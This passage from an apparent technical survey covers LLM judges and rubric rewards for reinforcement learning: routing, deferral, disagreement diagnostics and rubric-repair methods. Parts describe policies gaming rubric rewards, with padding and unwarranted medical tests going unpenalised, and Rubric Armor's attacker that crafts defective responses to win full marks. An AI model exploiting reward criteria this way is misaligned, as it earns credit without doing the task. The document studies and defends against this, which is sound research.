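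The benefit for trained policies was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, calculating each response's advantage by comparing it with the other three in its group. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended instructions, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons without routing. It won 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged a similar share chosen at random. The margin of error for each figure is about two points. The judge used six general qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, rather than a rubric for each prompt, so the evidence for rubric rewards is indirect.

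Routing responses to a second judge can raise accuracy only if that judge is right where the first is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the decision model, Jev, about twice as many as they would have if their errors were independent of Jev's. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors. Routing mainly saved money, because the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

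The overlap can be much smaller on other tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-6 made only 15 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, which tests judges on pairs of responses where one is objectively better. Judges may share more errors when they apply a loosely worded rubric than when a question has a definite answer, but the difference could also arise because the two papers used different second judges.

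A developer can also set a target for agreement with humans and let the number of judged cases vary. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) used three increasingly strong judges to assess summaries, with each passing its low-confidence cases to the next. At a 70% target, the judges together decided 93.0% of cases, and the weakest handled more than half. Stricter targets sent more cases to the stronger judges and left more undecided.

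### Evidence from marking students' answers

Researchers in automated marking have studied the same choice for longer, because a teacher can mark the answers a model defers. Many of them use SciEntsBank, a set of nearly 11,000 answers to school science questions, so their results are roughly comparable.

Deng, Farber and colleagues (*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, 2026) had one model mark each answer ten times and deferred the answer if too few runs agreed. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, 2026) combined several confidence signals in a small classifier. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, 2026) asked how many verdicts a model could make alone without exceeding a fixed error rate.

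| Study and task | Judge | Answers deferred | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, right or wrong | Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 77.4% |
| | | 14.4% | 81.1% |
| Deng and colleagues, five categories | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.2% | 59.3% |
| | | 46% | 64.1% |
| Cong and colleagues, right or wrong | GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 70.4% |
| | | 40% | about 90% |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, right or wrong | GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 79.1% |
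| | | about 80% | 90% |
| | | 88.5% | 95% |

Deferral worked fairly well for simple verdicts. The first two rows imply that the model was right on about 52% of the additional answers it deferred, so it had mostly been guessing on them. With five categories, it was right on about 53% of the additional answers it deferred, not far below the 64.1% on those it kept, so the teacher would have to re-mark many answers that the model had marked correctly. Even when all ten runs agreed that an answer was right or wrong, 18.9% of the verdicts were mistaken.

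Cong and colleagues achieved 90% accuracy while deferring half as many answers as Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, probably because Cong's classifier learned from human marks on a tenth of the answers. One of the classifier's inputs was how mixed the human marks were within each group of answers with similar meanings. This comes close to measuring ill-defined areas directly. If nearly identical answers receive different marks, the marking standard may be unclear there, though the graders may also have been careless.

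These studies also test the kind of signal that RaRE takes from its judges. Cong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities for its possible verdicts were the worst of three signals at separating correct from incorrect marks. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found these probabilities poorly calibrated, meaning that a probability of 90% did not correspond to 90% accuracy. Self-reported confidence was better calibrated, but for their larger models the probabilities ranked errors slightly better on two of three datasets. Confidence scores also clustered near the top of the scale, with 86% above 0.8, so a threshold that looks cautious may defer very few cases.

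The best signal of a disputed response depends on the task. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 measures of variation among five repeated grades, using 14 models and 14 sets of questions. The entropy of the grades, which is zero when all five match and grows as they spread out, ranked best on average, but the ranking changed considerably from one question to another. With Gemini 3 Flash, one of the strongest models, comparing the written explanations worked better than comparing the grades.

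A developer can correct a model's probabilities with a set of human-marked answers. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) did this by fitting a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. The best correction made them more extreme on a data-mining exam and less extreme on a set of engineering answers. The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to different accuracy on different tasks, but RaRE uses its judges' probabilities uncorrected.

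After the correction and further training on teachers' marks, the model in that exam accepted 35.1% of its own grades. Those grades agreed closely with the human ones (a weighted kappa of 0.882), while the grades it deferred agreed much less (0.535). The test contained only 131 answers, so the 0.882 figure is based on about 46.

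## Telling unclear wording from a weak judge

Disagreement can help a developer locate a possible problem, but the right fix depends on the cause. If the wording is unclear, the criterion needs rewriting. If a judge is weak, the developer should replace or retrain it, and rewriting the criterion may not help. If the response is a borderline case under an otherwise clear criterion, there may be nothing worth changing.

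A developer who concludes from disagreement that the wording is unclear is assuming three things, any of which could be false: that the verdicts on a response vary, that the judges are competent to apply the criterion, and that the response is not a borderline case.

### Where the inference breaks down

Verdicts may appear to vary because of how a program collects them. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) ran judges from three companies and found that one company's batch service ignored a setting meant to enforce the output format. None of 20 test outputs from the batch service had the required format, although the setting worked for all 20 requests sent individually. A program that misreads such outputs could record a disagreement between judges that gave the same verdict.

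The second premise fails more often. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges a rule with only one reading. The judges saw which of two responses had done better on each of five criteria, and were to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on some criterion, the correct answer was "underdetermined", and the rule banned going by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, handled every clear win and every tie correctly. Yet on 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, Mistral-Small-24B wrongly named a winner 119 times and GLM-4-9B did so 1,091 times. These two judges therefore disagreed on at least 972 pairs, and the wording caused none of that disagreement. Three models with reasoning switched on made only two such errors in 9,720 judgements.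 A judge that passes easy checks may still be unable to make the decision the rubric requires.

A judge can interpret a criterion correctly and still return the wrong verdict, as happened with the negated rule in the Korean support dialogues. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim had Claude Haiku 4.5 apply it to a response that consisted entirely of questions. The judge correctly explained that the response should fail, but returned the verdict "met". This was the judge's error, because the criterion ends with an instruction to mark it false if any step fails, which makes the correct verdict clear. Han and Kim instead treat it as an ambiguity in how a negated criterion translates into an output.

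An example for the third premise is the criterion "asks for the patient's location" applied to a response that asks which hospital fitted the stent. The answer would probably reveal roughly where the patient lives, but the question is not quite about that. Strictly speaking, this pair is ill-defined, but the criterion is clear for nearly every other response, and rewording it to settle the hospital question would make some other response borderline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that a judge still has to decide borderline cases even under fairly detailed rubrics.

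*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined 378 cases in which six judges disagreed about a citation and a human decided. In 29% of them, at least one judge gave half a mark although the rubric allowed only yes or no, which suggests that the citation was partly adequate more than that the judge misread the rule. In 44%, a single judge dissented. None of the six reliably matched the human on these cases, so a lone dissent doesn't establish that the dissenter is the weak judge. The judges' agreement with the human on whether the source supported the claim ranged from 43% to 67%.

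Agreement between judges doesn't show that a rubric is clearly worded, either. Pan and colleagues repeated their test with the two responses in the opposite order. In 577 cases a model chose the same wrong response both times, and it was always the response favored by most of the criteria, even though the rule had banned deciding by majority. Judges that count criteria this way would probably also agree when a rubric doesn't say which criteria matter most. For example, one response to a travel question names two options and their cost, while another recommends one option in under 12 words. Each meets two of four criteria, and either could win, depending on the weights. If the first response also met a fifth criterion, judges that count criteria would all choose it, though the rubric would still not support that choice.

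### Panels of readers

He et al. tried to measure how much a rule's text leaves open about how to apply it. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models, and had judges decide whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. To approximate the range of reasonable readings, they used two panels. One was five open models with no instructions on how to read the rule. The other was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which applied each rule under 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation.

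A judge using the "narrow" strategy keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, while one using the "broad" strategy follows what the rule's designer wanted to achieve. A third strategy, "omitted case", does not allow the judge to extend a rule to situations its text does not address. For the criterion "considers the patient's location", a judge might accept a remark about regional guidelines under the narrow strategy but reject it under the broad one.

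The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the panel's verdicts:

disagreement = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here y is a verdict, yes or no, and p(y) is the share of readers who gave it. The result is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. In a panel of five, one dissenter gives 0.72 and two give 0.97. In a panel of 12, one dissenter gives 0.41.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about the rule that a response "must clearly recognize a right to universal equality", with an average disagreement of 0.81. But when the single model applied the 12 strategies, this rule was the most stable, with a disagreement of at most 0.03. The rule against torture and cruelty ranked third for disagreement between strategies, but the five models were unanimous about it in 76% of conversations.

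A likely reason for the first result is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and the rule does not specify whether it applies to a conversation about a recipe, for example. Each model may handle such cases in its own way, and do so consistently under every strategy. Testing one model under many strategies would then miss the gap in the wording, while comparing models exposes it.

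He and colleagues next told all five models to use the same strategy. They did this for the five rules that had divided the models most, on 5,000 conversations:

| Rule, shortened | No strategy | Best shared strategy | Worst shared strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility, prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
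| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best strategy for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third, so part of the disagreement probably came from different ways of reading the text. The rest could come from judge errors, borderline responses or ambiguity in the strategy. No strategy was best for every rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 strategies did more to disturb existing agreement than to resolve disputes.

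The other approach was to change the text of the rules. A smaller Qwen model learned through reinforcement learning to revise the five rules on which the 12 strategies disagreed most. Its reward gave 80% of the weight to agreement among the strategies and 20% to staying close to the original text. On new conversations, the best revisions lowered disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. The same Qwen judge produced both sets of figures, so they do not show that different models would agree on the revised rules.

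Some of the gain also came from changing what the rule requires. The original requires responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision requires only that they "not promote or condone" it. Taken literally, the original rule would fail a response that has nothing to do with torture, such as a soup recipe, and the revision would pass it. A duty to speak against something is stricter than a ban on endorsing it, though most of the seven people who compared the versions thought the meaning had mostly survived.

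A simpler method prompted a model for revisions and kept the least disputed one, but it strayed much further from the original rules. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. Only one of this method's five revisions was accepted by a majority of the annotators.

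### The same rule alone and in a larger set

A judge's reading of a rule can also depend on the text around it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Six judges assessed 500 scenarios and were given each rule alone in one condition and all 57 together in the other. In one scenario, a user asks whether melatonin is safe as a sleep aid for a 10-year-old, and the response calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

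Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two conditions, and in almost all of these cases the judge was more lenient with the full set. This matters for rubrics because the judge sees all the criteria together under implicit aggregation, but often sees only one at a time under explicit aggregation.

Liao and colleagues also count how often the verdict on a whole set of rules differs from the strictest of the verdicts on each rule separately. This inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of that rise occurs simply because more rules give the judge more chances to err. A judge that wrongly reported a violation of each rule 1% of the time, independently, would report at least one in 2% of scenarios with two rules and in 44% with 57. The shifts on individual rules are therefore better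 evidence that context changes how the judge reads a rule.

To test whether training could close the gap, Liao and colleagues trained one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, with GRPO. The main reward was the estimated probability that its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the strictest of the original model's verdicts on individual rules. On new scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so it mostly learned to make its whole-set verdicts match its individual ones. Liao and colleagues consider it equally valid to change the individual verdicts to match the whole-set ones. A judge that sees "be creative" alone may fault a plain answer to an arithmetic question, and the surrounding rules may rightly make it more lenient. The result shows that training can make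 a judge more consistent, but it doesn't establish which of the judge's readings was correct.

RuleForge, another method in the same paper, keeps the judge fixed and rewrites the rules. One component revises the rules while another searches for scenarios where a panel of 12 reading strategies still produces different results. The two best revised sets made the judge consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of new scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4.0% where it had been consistent. Both sets added explicit priorities and exemptions. Since retraining the judge and rewriting the rules each reduced the inconsistency, the success of either one does not prove that the part it changed was the source of the problem. Liao and colleagues conclude that both the judge's reasoning and the design of the rules contributed.

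### A crossed test

A developer can separate the possible causes by varying the judge, the wording and the response independently and collecting a verdict for every combination. Each paraphrase of the criterion should keep its meaning, including its vagueness. Some responses should have obvious verdicts, so that the test also measures the judge's competence.

The verdicts in this table are invented. Each cell shows the verdict under the original wording, then under a paraphrase ("takes the patient's location into account" for the first criterion, "asks where the patient is located" for the second).

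| Criterion | Response | Judge X | Judge Y | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "considers the patient's location" | Asks where the patient lives | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| | Notes that guidelines differ by region | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| | Notes that practice varies between countries | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| | Offers general reassurance only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "asks for the patient's location" | Asks where the patient lives | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
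| | Asks which hospital fitted the stent | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| | Notes that guidelines differ by region | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Judge Z fails a response that asks where the patient lives and passes one that offers only reassurance. It makes mistakes on obvious cases under both criteria, and its verdicts change with the paraphrase. This pattern suggests that the judge is weak, so the developer should ignore its verdicts when assessing the wording.

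Judges X and Y are right on every obvious case. Under the first criterion, they disagree on both remarks about regional differences, and neither changes its verdicts under the paraphrase. Judge X rejects a similar remark under the second criterion, so it isn't simply lenient. The likely cause is the word "considers", which allows both readings. If both judges had passed the remarks under one paraphrase and failed them under the other, that would also point to the wording, provided the paraphrases were equivalent.

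Under the second criterion, X and Y disagree only about the hospital question. To check whether this is a borderline case, the developer can write close variants of the response. If both judges pass a variant that asks which city the hospital is in and fail one that asks which surgeon operated, the criterion is unclear for only a narrow range of responses. It would still be worth rewriting if the policy often asked about hospitals.

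A real test needs more responses, and several runs of each combination to tell a stable split from chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a pattern like that of X and Y. Its judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but, depending on the criterion, disagreed substantially with one another. The paper suggests that some of its criteria may be underspecified, which is plausible, but judges with different fixed biases would produce the same pattern. Agreement on obvious cases would be evidence against that alternative.

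HealthBench's physician data lack a crossed design, which makes the sources of disagreement hard to separate. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for particular physicians reading particular criteria differently, the share of disagreement attributed to the criterion alone fell by half. But 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained, and without repeat gradings we can't tell how much of it came from one-off grading mistakes.

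### Reliability measures for each criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that can supply some of these measurements. It sends each criterion to each judge in a separate call, which prevents the other criteria from influencing the verdict, and calculates agreement criterion by criterion. For yes-or-no verdicts it uses Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

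In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 criteria to reports by three research systems. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, and the kappa of 0.53 implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement.

The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. A developer might start by checking the wording of the critical analysis criteria, but the difference could also come from the judges, because critical analysis is harder to assess.

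In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, one judge was easy to recognise as weak. Three models applied the same six criteria to chatbot conversations that had reference labels. Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%. The Llama model's kappa was about zero, so its disagreements with the other two carry almost no information about the criteria's wording.

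For graded criteria, Autorubric uses a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap. In a separate run on these conversations, Gemini matched the exact label on the graded criteria only 38–58% of the time, but was within one step 85–93% of the time. Borderline responses would produce near misses like these, whereas wide gaps more often suggest different readings or a serious judge error. The software also lets a judge answer "cannot assess", so that missing information does not have to be recorded as a failed criterion.

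### Rewriting the criterion as a test

The strongest check is to rewrite the suspect criterion and grade the same responses again. First, the rubric's author should record the intended verdicts on those responses without seeing the judges' answers. If the judges then agree with each other more and match the author at least as often as before, unclear wording was probably a cause. If they agree more but match the author less, the new wording has led them to the wrong reading. If nothing changes, the problem may be the judge, the response or a poor rewrite. The check also needs a control, because almost any added detail or example might increase agreement.

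Han and Kim ran a version of this test with a plan fixed in advance. Five judges graded texts from three benchmarks, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses that had divided them most. It saw the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses with the same instructions. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the results were:

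| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The first measure, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, but works with any number of judges. The second, Kendall's tau, compares the judges' ranking of the summaries with the experts'. Rewriting the disputed clauses increased agreement among the judges and rewriting the others did not, so disagreement had identified clauses whose wording affected the verdicts. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The editor model had no information about which reading the experts intended. It also came from the same model family as three of the five judges, which may have made a shared reading easier to reach.

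Greater agreement between judges did not make each judge more consistent with itself. After the rewrite, Claude Opus 5.5 gave different scores in 11.3% of repeated comparisons, up from 8.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.2%, up from 6.2%. On the other two benchmarks, neither agreement between judges nor each judge's consistency changed enough to meet the thresholds set in advance. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test cases.

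Another competent person's verdicts may not be a good substitute for the rubric author's. Pan and colleagues tested a similar substitution on MultiPref, a dataset in which people scored responses on several criteria and also gave an overall preference. When a program applied the rule from their earlier test to a person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When it used the average of other people's scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. Using just one other person's scores had about the same effect, so averaging was not the cause. Because the program applied the rule perfectly every time, the extra conflicts came from differences between people's scores.

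## Repairing a rubric once its weak areas are found

A developer who has located an ill-defined area can drop the criterion, ignore the disputed responses, rewrite the criterion, split it, add another one, or ask an expert what it should mean. Dropping and ignoring are the cheapest, because a program can do either during training without changing any text. They teach the policy different things, though. Suppose the location criterion in the stent group (weight 3) reads "considers the patient's location", and its author wants the policy to ask where the patient lives. The second and third responses only remark that guidelines differ by region. The training judge accepts this remark and a second judge rejects it. The advantages would be:

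| Remedy | 1. Asks where the patient lives, gives no interval | 2 and 3. Give an interval, note regional differences | 4. Offers general reassurance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | 0.86 | −1.59 |
| Drop the criterion | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Ignore the disputed responses | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Reword to "asks for the patient's location" | 1.15 | 0.23 | −1.61 |

Dropping the criterion gives a question about location no more reward than empty reassurance. Ignoring the disputed responses still ranks the question first, but it also removes the credit that the second and third responses clearly earned for giving an interval. Only the new wording restores the intended advantages, and writing it requires knowing what the author intended.

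Few repair methods use uncertainty in the verdicts to choose what to repair. Han and Kim used it when they rewrote the clauses their judges disagreed on most. Other methods use different signals, such as how many responses pass a criterion or whether a deliberately bad response can earn full marks.

### The case against dropping

The requirements that are hardest to word may matter most. It is easier to write a clear criterion for a word limit than for sound clinical judgement. HealthBench's physicians disagreed most about seeking context, and Rao and Callison-Burch's judges about critical analysis. A filter that removes whatever judges dispute could therefore leave a rubric that rewards only what is easy to check. The policy could then ignore the removed requirements without losing reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for instance, adding an unwarranted high-risk test to a medical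 answer did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

The filter in *RAR^2* partly answers this objection because it never drops a criterion with a weight of 8 or more in absolute value. But this protection depends on accurate weights, so the filter can still drop a criterion that its author undervalued at 7.

The noise that remains in a protected criterion can be large. If the judge guesses, a criterion of weight w adds w²/4 to the variance of the unnormalised score, which is 16 for a weight of 8 and 1 for a weight of 2. Averaging five verdicts reduces the 16 to 3.2, which is still more than the variance from a single guess at the lighter criterion. A developer should therefore start by rewriting the criteria that are both protected and unstable. RAR² identifies these as a by-product but does not change their wording. Dropping makes more sense for a low-weight criterion that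 nobody can explain, or one that repeats another.

### Stricter credit and clearer wording

Fan and Yoon blame both loose criteria and lenient judges for credit given to absent content, and their method, MetaRubric, tries to correct both. The judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the response correctly fulfils the requirement, coverage whether the required information or action is there at all, and support whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The lowest score counts:

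credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

If a lenient judge gives the remark about regional guidelines 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, because the response contains no question, the credit is 0, the minimum of the three scores. A response that states the wrong sample size for a study gets high coverage but low satisfaction. Taking the minimum helps only if the judge notices the gap on at least one score. If the criterion is worded "considers the patient's location", the judge could reasonably give the remark full coverage as well.

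Two further terms apply to the response as a whole:

rubric reward = min(weighted credit, overall support) × (1 + Q) / 2

Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. With a weighted credit of 0.8, overall support of 0.6 and a Q of 0.5, the reward is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Unsupported claims and padding therefore lower the reward even if no criterion covers them. On most tasks, a small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the response, and its score has 0.3 times the weight of the rubric reward.

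MetaRubric revises the rubric between stages of training. It first shifts weight towards groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, by a factor of at most 1.2 in the published settings. A model then reads the initial rubric, the current one and a response from the policy, and may rewrite one ambiguous criterion to make it clearer without changing what it requires. MetaRubric accepts the revision only if agreement with a reference panel rises by more than 0.02 on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged.

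Fan and Yoon's own example shows how hard that rule is to follow. Changing "considers" to "asks" in the location criterion excludes the disputed remark, but also a list of schedules by region, which clearly met the old wording. A strict reviewer should reject this revision unless the author confirms that the criterion always required a question.

The panel also offers limited protection, because GPT-5.4-mini acts as training judge, proposer, reviewer and reference panel, though in separate calls with different instructions. If that model consistently misreads a criterion, a revision that writes the misreading into the rubric could pass every check. A revision is triggered when a model flags the wording as ambiguous after seeing one response. MetaRubric does not compare repeated verdicts or measure disagreement between different judges.

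Fan and Yoon trained three small policies and tested them on PubMedQA, which has 500 questions to answer with yes, no or maybe from a research abstract, and on the accuracy criteria of the hard HealthBench subset:

| Policy and test | GRPO, fixed rubric | Best other algorithm, fixed rubric | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.40 | 76.60 | 78.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
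| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.00 | 76.60 | 76.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.60 | 70.80 | 72.00 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric also trains with GRPO, so the first column is the fair comparison, and MetaRubric scores higher in all six cases. PubMedQA has an answer key, so a lenient test judge can't explain the improvement there. But changing only the algorithm improved scores almost as much, and the remaining differences on PubMedQA are small enough to be due to chance. Each result comes from one training run.

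In the ablations, changing the rubric during training seemed to matter more than giving credit more strictly. With Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, removing the coverage and support checks lowered the score by 1.22 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. The frozen version would then score about 9.85, below ordinary GRPO.

Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh policy on the final rubric, without revising it further. That policy scored only 9.04, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model and 10.56 for GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision fits the policy's errors at that stage. They may be right, but the result is no evidence that the final rubric, used on its own, is better than the original.

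The reported number of revisions also doesn't fit the published settings. Fan and Yoon report that 4,727 HealthBench criteria, or 45.2%, changed at least once. Their settings allow one proposal per stage, three passes through the data and nine pairs of prompts per update. Even with all 4,000 available conversations and a new stage after every update, that would permit only about 1,300 revisions. The reported runs must have used other settings or counted proposals differently.

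### Splitting a criterion, and when to stop

Splitting suits a criterion that combines several qualities. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method based on splitting, called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A model writes an initial rubric after seeing the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model breaks it into finer ones. One filter removes new criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and another removes near-duplicates. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

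Shen and colleagues justify this with a bound on how often the weighted criteria pick the wrong response from a pair. Each criterion has an edge μ, its average vote for the better response on a scale from −1 to 1. It also has noise, which includes the effects of unclear wording and judge errors. With weights w, and V as the variance of the weighted noise,

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−(Σ wμ)² / 2V)

If m criteria have equal weights, the same edge, the same noise variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two criteria's noise, the bound becomes

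P(wrong choice) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

Suppose each criterion favors the better response 70% of the time and the worse one otherwise, so μ is 0.4, and let σ² be 1. If the noise is independent across criteria, going from seven criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 0.57 to 0.20. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1, the same increase lowers the bound only from 0.70 to 0.58, and no number of criteria can bring it below 0.45. Splitting a criterion therefore helps if the pieces provide separate information, but does little if they restate the same requirement.

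RRD therefore also gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are positively correlated. If three criteria have equal variances, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is independent, the correlated pair's share of the total weight drops from 67% to 60%.

The bound doesn't show that splitting an actual criterion will produce pieces with a positive edge. RRD also doesn't measure the noise that unclear wording causes. It splits criteria that discriminate poorly between responses, so it would split a clear safety requirement that every good response meets and leave alone a vague criterion that judges happen to mark as met only twice.

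On 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric written from the prompt alone. Showing the rubric writer sample responses raised this to 66.8%. RRD reached 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with the adjusted weights. Most of the improvement over the prompt-only rubric came from seeing responses, before any splitting. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the samples, falling to 60.3% when a small Llama model replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of their two sources.

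Training with RRD raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy's score on a general test of open-ended tasks from 77.9% to 82.8%. Training with unsplit rubrics written from sample responses raised it to 79.2%. Shen and colleagues also report that the training reward rose by up to 160% with RRD and by 10–20% with earlier rubrics, but that comparison is less informative because each run's reward came from a different rubric.

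In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) warn against splitting criteria too finely. They recommend "maximum viable atomicity", meaning the smallest unit that is still meaningful. For example, a developer could split the bicarbonate criterion, which requires about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, into separate criteria for recommending a dose, using the right unit, spreading the dose over four hours, and getting the amount right. Each of these criteria is clear, but a response that recommends 600 milliequivalents over four hours would be rewarded for meeting three of the four, although the patient would receive four times the intended dose.

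Mehta and colleagues did not test this advice separately. Shen and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that very fine criteria may track accidental features of the sample responses. Before splitting a criterion, it is useful to check whether a response that meets only some of the pieces deserves any credit.

### Adding what the rubric omits

Rewording or splitting criteria cannot add a requirement that the rubric's author never thought of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* looks for such requirements during training. At each step, the current policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a control policy, either the initial one or the one from the previous step, writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in pairs, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method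 adds about eight new criteria to the original rubric for that update.

For example, one rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide requires only that the response mention limewater turning milky, so a response that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still earns full marks. Comparing it with a response that lacks the remark makes the padding visible. The comparison can also reveal a useful point that no criterion rewards, such as that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

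A bound supports the approach:

error in the update ≤ typical gradient size × total weight of the missing criteria

The error is the distance between the policy's actual update and the update it would receive from a complete rubric. The gradient size measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. The bound on the error is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so if that weight is 4 and the comparison finds a missing criterion with a weight of 3, adding it lowers the bound by three quarters. This holds only if the new criterion belongs in the complete rubric, because a mistaken one adds its own error. The bound also assumes the judge's verdicts on the existing criteria are correct, so it covers missing criteria but not unclear wording.

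Qwen2.5-7B policies trained with the extra criteria did better than those trained on the human-written rubrics alone. With the previous step's policy as the control, the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After correcting for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer responses probably account for a good part of the uncorrected gain. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four questions. Comparing pairs of responses worked better than having o3-mini read single responses, which gave a 48.1% win rate on AlpacaEval.

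This method adds criteria based on differences between responses and leaves the existing criteria unchanged, even if they are unclear. The new criteria can also be unclear. For example, one requires a response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration" without defining how much is too much. Developers who add criteria automatically would benefit from running the same stability checks on them as on the originals.

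*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. An attacker model tries to write a response that meets every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the ordinary judge gives the response full marks and a second judge, which assesses the response's quality directly, confirms that the defect is real and harmful. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have been preserved. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

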